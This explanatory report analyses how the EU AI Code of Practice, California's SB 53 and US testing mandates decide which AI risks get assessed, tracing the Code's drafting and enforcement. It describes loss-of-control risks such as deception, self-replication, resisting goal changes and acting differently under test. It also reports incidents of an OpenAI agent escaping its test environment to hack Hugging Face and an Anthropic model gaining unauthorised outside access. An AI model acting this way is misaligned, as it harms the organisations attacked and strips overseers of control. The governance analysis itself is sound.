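# How laws, codes and public institutions fix which AI risks get assessed

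## What a risk list is and how it decides what gets tested

In AI governance, a risk list is any official or company text that names the dangers testers should assess an advanced AI model for. Typical entries are help with making biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. A risk domain is a kind of danger that testers treat as one unit. Legislatures put risk lists in statutes, and governments put them in the mandates of their model-testing institutes. The European Union has one in a code of practice, and the major AI developers publish their own. People can misuse a model, and a model can malfunction, in far more ways than anyone has time to test for, so writing a list means choosing which dangers to test for.

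The lists apply to a small class of models. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of these. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", so they usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. California's law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later rounds of fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. Systemic risk is the Act's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations would normally fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk but not California's rules on frontier models.

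### From a named risk to a report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), gives the most detailed official account of how an assessment runs. Its chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties it covers. California's law sets out broadly the same sequence.

An assessment begins when somebody names a risk. A company that has signed the Code lists the risks its model could pose, works out which are systemic, and adds four that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

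The company then describes a route to harm, called a risk scenario in the Code. A test score means little without one. According to a draft guideline on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the risk depends partly on what malicious people want and can afford, how others build the model into applications, and what defences society already has. If the named risk is that a model helps someone make a pathogen, a useful scenario would specify who is making it (a lone graduate student or a well-funded group, for example), which steps the model makes easier, and what would still stand in the way, such as the checks that sellers of synthetic DNA run on their customers.

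With a scenario in hand, testers can build or choose tests. The simplest are sets of questions with known answers. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model's help and without it, which comes closer to the real question and costs a good deal more. Experts have not settled how to run one well: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft on the subject, with comments open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" is for super intelligence, the agency's current term for AI.)

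Scoring also involves judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability test did not show whether the model could do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. This is defensible, but it reflects a preference for overestimating the model's ability over underestimating it, not a measurement of that ability.

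The company then compares the results with a threshold. Most thresholds are risk tiers, which are predefined levels of danger or capability that trigger set safeguards when a model reaches them. Under the Code, tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. It may also revise its tiers later, but it must record how and why and, within five business days, send the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, therefore slightly overstates the constraint when it emphasizes that companies fix their tiers beforehand and so cannot loosen them to suit a launch.

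OpenAI's handling of cyber risk in 2026 followed this pattern. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which the company had defined itself. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without anyone guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation meant stronger safeguards for its release.

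As the last step, a signatory sends the AI Office a report before putting a model on the EU market. The report justifies in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the whole process. Signatories publish only summaries for the public, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

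All of these later steps depend on a risk first being named. Under the Code, companies write scenarios for "each identified systemic risk", analyse each one, and set tiers or other criteria for it. A danger that nobody has identified gets no scenario, so nobody designs a test for it, there is no result to compare with a threshold, and the report contains no finding about it. The report must document how the company arrived at its list of risks, so an official can ask why a risk is missing, but only if the official thinks of that risk independently.

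The Code has two partial remedies for risks that a company misses. First, evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers probe a model for unexpected behaviour instead of working through a fixed set of tasks. But this testing is meant to help the company understand a risk it has already identified, so testers would find an unrelated danger more or less by luck. Second, signatories monitor how people use the model after release, and they must take account of serious incidents and near misses when they next draw up their list. A missed risk can be added this way, though perhaps only after it has hurt someone.

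### Five ways a list can bind

What a company risks by ignoring a list depends on the kind of text that contains it.

The most direct case is a statutory definition that sets the scope of a legal duty. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" to cover mass casualties or very large property damage by one of a few listed routes. Nearly everything a large developer owes under the act depends on this definition. The developer must publish a safety framework, meaning its policy on which risks it assesses and what it does about them, and the act defines this framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The framework's thresholds are for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer's reports summarise assessments of catastrophic risk.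 If a danger falls outside the definition, the developer can leave it out of all these documents without breaking the law. The definition does not fix how well anyone must test. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version observed that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only made developers explain whether and how they assess such risks. The enacted text is similar, although it adds that a large developer must follow the framework it publishes.

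A list can also bind companies because following it helps them show that they comply with a law. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but is vague about what this involves, and the Code fills in the detail. Signing is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may use other appropriate methods to show that it meets the Act. But regulators will take adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, which CSET regards as a strong incentive to sign. A company that does not sign, as Meta said in 2025 it would not, still has to persuade the AI Office that its own choice of risks is adequate, and the Code's list is the obvious thing to compare it with. This pressure has grown since 2 August 2026, when, as Martino Lena describes, the Commission gained the power to demand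 documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

Risk lists in the mandates of testing institutes bind the tester, not the developer. The official page of the US government's testing centre, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Companies work with the centre under voluntary agreements, so this mandate places no obligation on them, but it does guide whom the centre hires and which tests it builds. Funding matters as much as the mandate's wording, because listing a risk achieves little if nobody is there to test for it. When the centre took an earlier name in 2025, CIO Dive, a trade publication, noted that proposed cuts to NIST's budget and the departure of key staff had already raised doubts about the agency's capacity.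 Conversely, an institute can attract strong staff without enforcement powers. The Code's chairs pointed to the UK AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, as the model for recruiting top technical staff into government.

Some lists have no legal force and spread because others copy them. The Code's drafters, for example, chose its four risks "taking into account international approaches". SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into its framework. A domain in an international standard can therefore enter a Californian company's policy without a vote in the legislature, although the law doesn't require the developer to adopt every item in the standard. CSET thinks the cost of training makes developers unlikely to train separate models for separate jurisdictions, so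 an assessment done for Brussels may cover the model that everyone uses.

The remaining way is a company's own promise. OpenAI itself wrote the Preparedness Framework, the safety framework under which it judged Astra to be at the Critical level. A company can also change its own framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to that level. Only reputation used to hold companies to such promises. Under SB 53, a large developer must now comply with the framework it has published, must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. As written, however, these duties cover only the part of a framework that deals with catastrophic risk. If a developer promised to test for, say,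 emotional dependence on chatbots and later dropped the promise, SB 53 would probably not apply.

### Reading a list

A reader can predict most of what a list will do in practice from three features. One is whether the list is closed or open. A closed list limits the duty to the risks it names. SB 53's definition is closed because the harm has to come from a model "doing any of the following", which introduces three items. An open-ended duty is a duty to find and assess risks that no text has named in advance. The Code has four fixed entries and an open-ended duty, because signatories must also search for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

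In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a company cannot treat the examples that follow the word as the full set. The words "such as" in the American centre's mandate also allow the centre to take up risks beyond cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but that sentence does not require it to look for them. When lists are compared side by side, it is easy to miss that an open list does not by itself create a duty to look for further risks.

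Risk lists also differ in what their entries name. Some name harms, such as damage to public health. Others name capabilities, meaning what a model can do, or tendencies, meaning what it is inclined to do whether or not anyone asks. The European Commission's chapter separates these in its first appendix, which lists five types of harm, fourteen capabilities (including long-horizon planning and the ability to evade human oversight) and ten tendencies, which it calls propensities (including discriminatory bias and "colluding" with other AI systems). Each kind of entry leaves testers with a different problem. Capabilities are the easiest to test, but a high score on long-horizon planning does not show who would be harmed, and the skill is as useful to a logistics firm as to a criminal. An entry that names a harm makes the stakes clear, but testers must still work out what to measure. Tendencies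 are hard to test because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a possibility the Code's definition of deception explicitly covers.

Drafters can change the kind of entry on a risk list without attracting much notice. An earlier version of SB 53 separately defined "dangerous capabilities", but amendments folded that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to a later California Assembly analysis. A capability now counts under the act only to the extent that it could lead to the harm the act defines.

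Some lists also set a minimum harm, below which a danger does not count even if it is of a listed kind. SB 53 requires a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The single-incident condition can exclude very large losses. If criminals used a model to defraud two million people of $1,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but the case would fall below the threshold unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. The Code sets no figures and instead requires that a systemic risk have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. This gives companies and the AI Office more to argue about, but makes it harder for companies to escape on a technicality.

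The American centre's mandate sets no minimum size for a risk, but it is limited to "demonstrable" risks. This excludes risks for which the evidence is thin, however large they might turn out to be, whereas the Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for those risks.

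## The four risks the EU Code of Practice always requires

### The duty in the AI Act

The AI Act defines systemic risk and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and deal with any risk that fits the definition, but no article lists those risks. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, sets three conditions. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the businesses that build on the model to their customers.

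The condition about high-impact capabilities probably excludes the most risks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Even fairly weak models invent legal citations, for example, so a company could argue that this harm is not specific to the most advanced models, however many people it affects. The condition also shifts over time, because a capability that only the best models have today may be common in two years. The Code's chairs wanted the Commission to commit publicly to a narrow reading, under which the duties would cover only risks specific to frontier capabilities.

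Article 55, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires companies to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks come from developing a model, releasing it or using it. The word "possible" means that a company cannot wait for proof that a risk is real. The article also requires model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity for the model. It does not mention biological weapons, hacking or any other specific danger.

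A company can rely on the Code to show that it meets this duty only until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission requests in support of a law. It would carry more weight than the Code, because a company that followed it would be legally presumed to comply on the points it covered. The Code's list may therefore be temporary, because whoever writes the standard could choose different risks.

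### The basis for the four

Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists the four specified systemic risks and briefly states where they come from. The drafters started from the five types of harm in the Act's definition, considered the nature and sources of the risks, and took into account "international approaches". For the international approaches, they cite Article 56(1) of the Act, on codes of practice, and recital 110. Recitals are explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the law but which impose no duties of their own.

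Recital 110 of the Act lists eight concerns that international approaches had identified by the time legislators wrote it. The Code's drafters put these concerns in quite different parts of the document.

| Concern in recital 110 | Where it appears in the Code |
|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control | Control problems became the specified risk of loss of control; misuse runs through the other three |
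| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Specified risk |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Specified risk |
| Tool use, control of physical systems, interference with critical infrastructure | Mostly sources of risk; attacks on critical infrastructure also appear under cyber offence |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Part of loss of control |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | An example to consider in the open search, and a source of risk |
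| Disinformation and harm to privacy | Partly harmful manipulation; otherwise examples to consider in the open search |
| Chain reactions that affect a whole city, field of activity or community | A characteristic to weigh when deciding whether a risk is systemic |

The entries on weapons and cyber offence follow the recital closely, including its concern with lower barriers to entry. The recital gives less support for harmful manipulation. The closest risk it mentions is disinformation, which concerns false content, whereas manipulation concerns changes in what people believe or do and can work with true statements. Bias and discrimination have at least as much support in the recital, yet they did not become a specified risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk suggests one possible reason: weak models discriminate too. But the Code doesn't explain its individual entries, and the choice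 was contentious during drafting.

### How a company arrives at its own list

Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out the open search. The company first lists the risks that its model might pose and that might be systemic, under the five types of harm. In doing so, the company must consider the examples in Appendix 1.1, but it does not have to keep any of them. The examples include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power, and sexual images made without the subject's consent.

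The company must also use several kinds of evidence. Some is not specific to the model, such as published research, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts or the public. Some concerns the model itself and similar models, including other companies' models. The company must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that supports enforcement, even if that information is only released publicly. The AI Office can therefore make every signatory consider a new danger by publishing a warning about it, although each company still decides whether the danger is systemic for its own model.

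The company then weighs each candidate. Appendix 1.2 repeats the three conditions of the Act's definition as essential characteristics and adds six "contributing" ones:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can strike faster than anyone can respond
- it can set off other risks
- it is hard to reverse
- a few people or events could cause disproportionate harm.

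The Code has no scoring rule for these. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk. Besides the capabilities and tendencies described earlier, it names thirteen features of a model or its surroundings, including the number of users, access to tools, how easily someone could remove the safeguards, and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

Sexual images made without consent are a candidate risk that a company could rule out. They are on the list of examples, do serious harm and spread easily. But people can make them with small, specialised image models, so a company could reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. EU law deals with these images separately. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists AI systems that generate them among the Act's prohibited practices, with effect from December 2026.

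Concentration of power is harder to dismiss. More capable models could plausibly help a small group gain control of an economy or a state, but there is little direct evidence to test this. Under the Code's recitals, companies should extrapolate from current rates of adoption and research progress when they identify risks, so a lack of data is not a sufficient reason to leave this one out. Where the appendix is unclear, companies are supposed to read it in good faith, in light of how likely and severe the harm would be. But each company still decides whether a candidate risk is systemic, and it has less work to do if it decides the risk is not.

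This weighing does not apply to the four specified risks. A company must treat them as identified even if its search gave no sign of them, and even if its model seems very poor at chemistry. In such a case it must still do the assessment but can keep it short, because under the Code scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and the number and detail of scenarios need only be "appropriate".

### What each entry covers

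The CBRN entry concerns models that enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. It covers help at every stage from design and acquisition to release and use. It expressly includes both making it significantly easier for malicious people to start and significantly increasing the damage they could do. A company that tested only whether novices can follow a known recipe would miss the second kind of help, such as helping a trained scientist make an agent more dangerous. Because the entry includes accidents, it also covers people who mean no harm, such as a researcher who follows a model's advice and releases a pathogen by mistake.

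Loss of control means that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The risk to assess is that loss itself, so the entry does not require an attacker or any particular injury. It lists several possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems without human direction. The other three entries introduce their details with "includes", which marks a required minimum, while this one uses the slightly looser phrase "may emerge from". A company would therefore have more room to argue that one of these causes is irrelevant to its model, but it would need a good argument because, according to the recitals, the Code should be read in a way that serves its purpose.

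Cyber offence covers models that enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. As with CBRN, a model can help less skilled attackers or make skilled ones more destructive, for instance by finding security flaws automatically, writing the code to exploit them, or running many attacks at once. The attacks must be both large-scale and sophisticated. A model that helped thousands of petty criminals write better phishing emails would cause large-scale harm, but it is debatable whether the attacks would count as sophisticated. A company might instead have to identify this harm through the open search, as a risk to economic security.

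The entry on harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. The targets must be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so the entry would include a campaign to mislead voters or an attempt to deceive one central banker, but not a fraud against a single pensioner unless it formed part of something larger. The entry emphasises multi-turn conversations and cases in which people cannot tell that someone is influencing them. A test in which people read one AI-written paragraph and then report whether they changed their minds would therefore leave out much of what the entry describes.

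This risk is separate from the Act's ban on harmful AI-based manipulation. The ban prohibits a practice and can apply to an AI system built on a model of any size, while the Code requires the developer of a very capable model to work out in advance what people could do with it. A developer whose own products all comply with the ban could still have a manipulation risk to assess, because its customers might build something manipulative.

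### What being specified changes

Specifying a risk guarantees it a place on the company's list. The only other explicit effect is in Measure 4.1, which requires a company to decide in advance how it will judge whether each identified risk is acceptable. The company must use risk tiers for the four specified risks. It may use other criteria for any other risk, but only if tiers are unsuitable.

A company that had identified discrimination as a systemic risk might argue that no level of capability makes a model discriminatory, and set a maximum gap in error rates between groups of people instead. But manipulation is a specified risk, so the company has to produce measurable tiers for it even though a similar objection applies. How persuasive a model is depends on the audience, the subject and how long people talk to it.

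Loss of control also fits the requirement rather awkwardly. Whether people lose control of a model depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do. The Code lets companies include tendencies in a tier's definition, but the definition must also include capabilities. A tier could combine the ability to disable monitoring software with a measured tendency to do so, but it could not be based on the tendency alone.

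For each tier, the company's safety framework must describe in broad terms which safeguards the company would need once a model reached it. The framework must also estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions and uncertainties, and it must make its best efforts to gather information for the estimate after release. The AI Office should therefore receive a forecast on cyber offence from every signatory with a model in scope, and it can check those forecasts against later models. It may receive no forecast on risks to democratic processes, for example, if the companies that identified such a risk used other criteria. The forecasts seem a more important consequence of specification than the tiers, because they make companies plan for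 dangers that their current models do not yet pose.

Most of the Code's other requirements, including the scenarios, apply equally to every identified risk. The company must run evaluations that are at least state of the art and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be as simple as a rating of "moderate" or "critical". Testers must have enough time and must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. When the company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

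Every identified risk also requires outside testing. Before release, qualified evaluators independent of the company must test the model. After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who keep to the agreed conditions, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

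One of the two exceptions to the testing before release lets a company go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The company must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. This exception is more likely to matter for an unusual risk that the company identified itself than for cyber offence, where many specialists already work.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full process. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different route to harm. The company compares the two models separately for each risk. A small model trained heavily on code might therefore need new outside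 tests for cyber offence but not for CBRN.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Instead, the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discuss a company's practices with it and suggest improvements. The office still prefers to start with these talks and keeps its formal powers for when they are not enough. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled.

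The AI Office also works with companies through the Signatory Taskforce, which it set up in February 2026 and chairs. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories to the Code and said the group was meant to help them apply it consistently. The CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reported that at the group's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about how models are used in the real world could feed into assessments of systemic risk and complement tests done before release.

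Such a group could be especially useful for the four specified risks. The Code lets companies base their forecasts on estimates they produce together, and companies that agreed on common scenarios for harmful manipulation would at least be measuring the same thing. But if every company adopts the same scenario, they will all miss whatever it leaves out.

When enforcement began, the Commission described the risks a little differently from the Code. The notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) gives the four specified risks as examples and adds "threats to fundamental rights". The notice cannot add a fifth specified risk to the Code, which treats fundamental rights as one of five types of harm under which companies must search for risks. But companies must take relevant public information from the AI Office into account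 when they list candidate risks, so a signatory with nothing to report on fundamental rights should expect officials to ask why.

The AI Office took its first formal step three weeks later, on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents,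 l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies, which is many more than the few the Code's chairs had in mind for its safety chapter.

The AI Office then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office requested information from the companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In September, a Commission spokesperson had already pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) called this power the sharpest tool in the Act.

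These incidents do not fit neatly under one of the four headings. The entry on cyber offence is about "enabling" attacks, which most naturally describes a model that helps a human attacker. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks on its own looks more like loss of control. The heading affects what a company tests, because a cyber offence scenario would lead it to check whether criminals can get round its product's safeguards, and a loss of control scenario would lead it to check its own test environments. A careful company would write both scenarios. The Code's incident reporting rules avoid the problem because their deadlines depend on the harm, whichever risk the company had assessed. A company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten to report a death.

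Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. The text supports both sides, at least where the model had not yet been released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from "the development" of a model, and the Code requires assessment throughout a model's life, including before release. Under the narrower reading, a company would still have to assess loss of control before release, but the Commission might have little power over an accident during testing.

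The Commission has since asked for more information. According to a November report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the two companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Other companies have a reason to pay attention, because the Code lists a serious incident involving a similar model as an example of grounds for a company to update its own report to the AI Office.

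So far these accounts describe requests for information and a public warning, but no fine, compulsory evaluation or recall. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urge EU leaders to use the full range of powers. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results.

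That capacity is in doubt. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an earlier finding by Pour Demain that planned staffing looked inadequate, and a recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In 2025 the Code's chairs worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and thinking about what it meant for the office's work, so they asked for a dedicated foresight unit. By November 2026 the office was at least presenting reviews of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum. The office's capacity matters most for the open search, because the four specified risks come to officials' attention automatically.

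## How the EU list was drafted and disputed

The list of specified risks, which are compulsory, shrank from six to five to four while the Code was being drafted, and the rules for all other risks changed each time. The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and finished the text in July 2025. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris report in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025) that close to 1,000 stakeholders from companies, universities and civil society took part.

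### Six risks, then five, then four

The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, committed companies to treating six risks as systemic. Companies "may identify further systemic risks", such as major accidents and large-scale privacy violations, but did not have to. The chairs were still asking for advice on what makes a risk systemic, which risks to add, and what to do about AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

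A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) cut the list to five and set out the criteria behind it. Some came from the Act's definition, and some concerned the nature of the risk, such as how fast harm could spread. Three were practical: whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a model's developer can assess it, and whether anyone has shown that such an assessment is possible. The AI Office noted that some of this material might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" must mean the same thing whether or not a company signs the Code.

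The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the list to four risks. It also left out the practical criteria, which the chairs thought might change over time or depend on a company's circumstances.

| | Nov 2024 | Dec 2024 | Mar 2025 | Jul 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the compulsory group | Types of systemic risks | Selected systemic risks | Selected types of systemic risk | Specified systemic risks |
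| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, with election interference as an example | Compulsory, with election interference as an example | Compulsory, with no mention of elections | Compulsory, with a mention of democratic processes |
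| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | For consideration | For consideration |
| Privacy | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
| Sexual images of children or without consent | Open question | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
| Name of the group for consideration | None | Additional risks for consideration | Other types of risks for potential consideration | Examples under "Types of risks" |
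| Duty towards other risks | May identify them | Must consider them | Must select any that are foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Must list candidates and decide which are systemic |

Automated AI research was the first risk to lose its separate entry. The first draft had listed it out of concern that models doing AI research could greatly speed up development and lead to unpredictable new models. In December, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) objected that this was not itself a risk and could at most contribute to others. (Many users of Hugging Face's platform are small or open-source developers.) The chairs took much the same view in the second draft, explaining that capabilities are not risks in themselves, and moved automated research under loss of human oversight.

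This change also narrowed what the entry covers. The final text lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as one way people might lose control. If a company's researchers used a model to work five times faster but still directed it, the first draft's entry would have covered this fairly clearly. The final text no longer lists the faster pace as a concern in itself, so the company would have to assess it only if it might lead to loss of control or some other systemic risk.

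Discrimination stayed on the list for one draft longer. The December version limited the entry to illegal discrimination that stems from a model's own tendencies, and excluded deliberate misuse. One of its examples was a model that passes the same discriminatory pattern to many products built on it. This example is probably the best argument for making the model's developer responsible, since a firm that buys a recruitment tool may be unable to see the bias or remove it from the model. In March the chairs moved discrimination to the list of risks for consideration. Discriminatory bias remained among the possible sources of risk, and the manipulation entry covered exploiting people because of protected characteristics such as ethnicity.

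### The dispute over the third draft

In notes to the March draft, the chairs said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better: the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They also wanted to avoid fixing too small a set while so much was uncertain, and to leave room for companies to assess more risks later. They made risk tiers compulsory only for the four because stakeholders had told them that tiers might not suit other risks.

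On 25 March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament and the member states published a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become voluntary, which they said the legislators had never intended. They argued that the chairs had confused which models the rules cover with which risks developers must assess. Advanced capabilities help decide whether a model is covered, but the developer of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks from its wide use.

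Civil society groups took the same side in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organization. Signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the 5Rights Foundation. They argued that the draft had replaced an investigation of risks with a selection by the company, and that outside assessors would examine only what the company had selected. They also rejected the argument, which they attributed to the chairs' explainer, that following existing safety frameworks would make compliance easier. They wrote that only one of the company frameworks it cited tried to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material.

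"Voluntary" was a slight exaggeration, because the March draft did require a company to select any other systemic risk it could reasonably foresee, provided the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. But the company had to consult the list of other risks only "as appropriate" and did not have to search systematically, so it could have avoided the subject fairly easily.

The complaint of a downgrade was also more accurate for some risks than for others. Discrimination had been compulsory in both earlier drafts, and election interference had been part of a compulsory entry. Privacy and sexual images had never been compulsory. In its response to the first draft, CDT (2024) had criticised their omission from the compulsory risks, along with the brief treatment of discrimination at the end of the list. For privacy and sexual images, the March draft mainly replaced a plain commitment to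 consider them with a more conditional one.

### What "specific to" means

The legal disagreement was about Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Suppose the newest model marks down job applicants who write in African American English, and a three-year-old model does the same. On the narrower reading, this risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and so falls outside the definition, however many employers use the new model. On the negotiators' reading, the new model is already subject to the rules, and its wide use can make the discrimination systemic.

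The wording favours the narrower reading. If "specific to" only identified which models the rules cover, it would add little, because Article 51 already does that. The rest of the Act gives the negotiators more support. Recital 110 mentions democratic processes, bias and discrimination in explaining systemic risk. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser, legislators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. That code lists bias and privacy among the matters developers should attend to. But the recital does not clearly override the words "specific to" in the article.

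Their stronger argument concerns DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. By its developer's account, R1 took too little computation to train to meet the Act's automatic threshold. The Commission could still have designated it as a model with systemic risk, partly because of how many people used it. It would be strange if, as the narrower reading allows, the number of users could help bring a model under the rules but its developer could then ignore harms that come mainly from that number.

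CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also challenged the chairs by their own criterion, citing research in which larger language models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If discrimination can grow with capability, some of it might pass even the narrower test. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because a risk can increase with capability without being specific to the most advanced models, but it weakens any assumption that discrimination will disappear as models improve.

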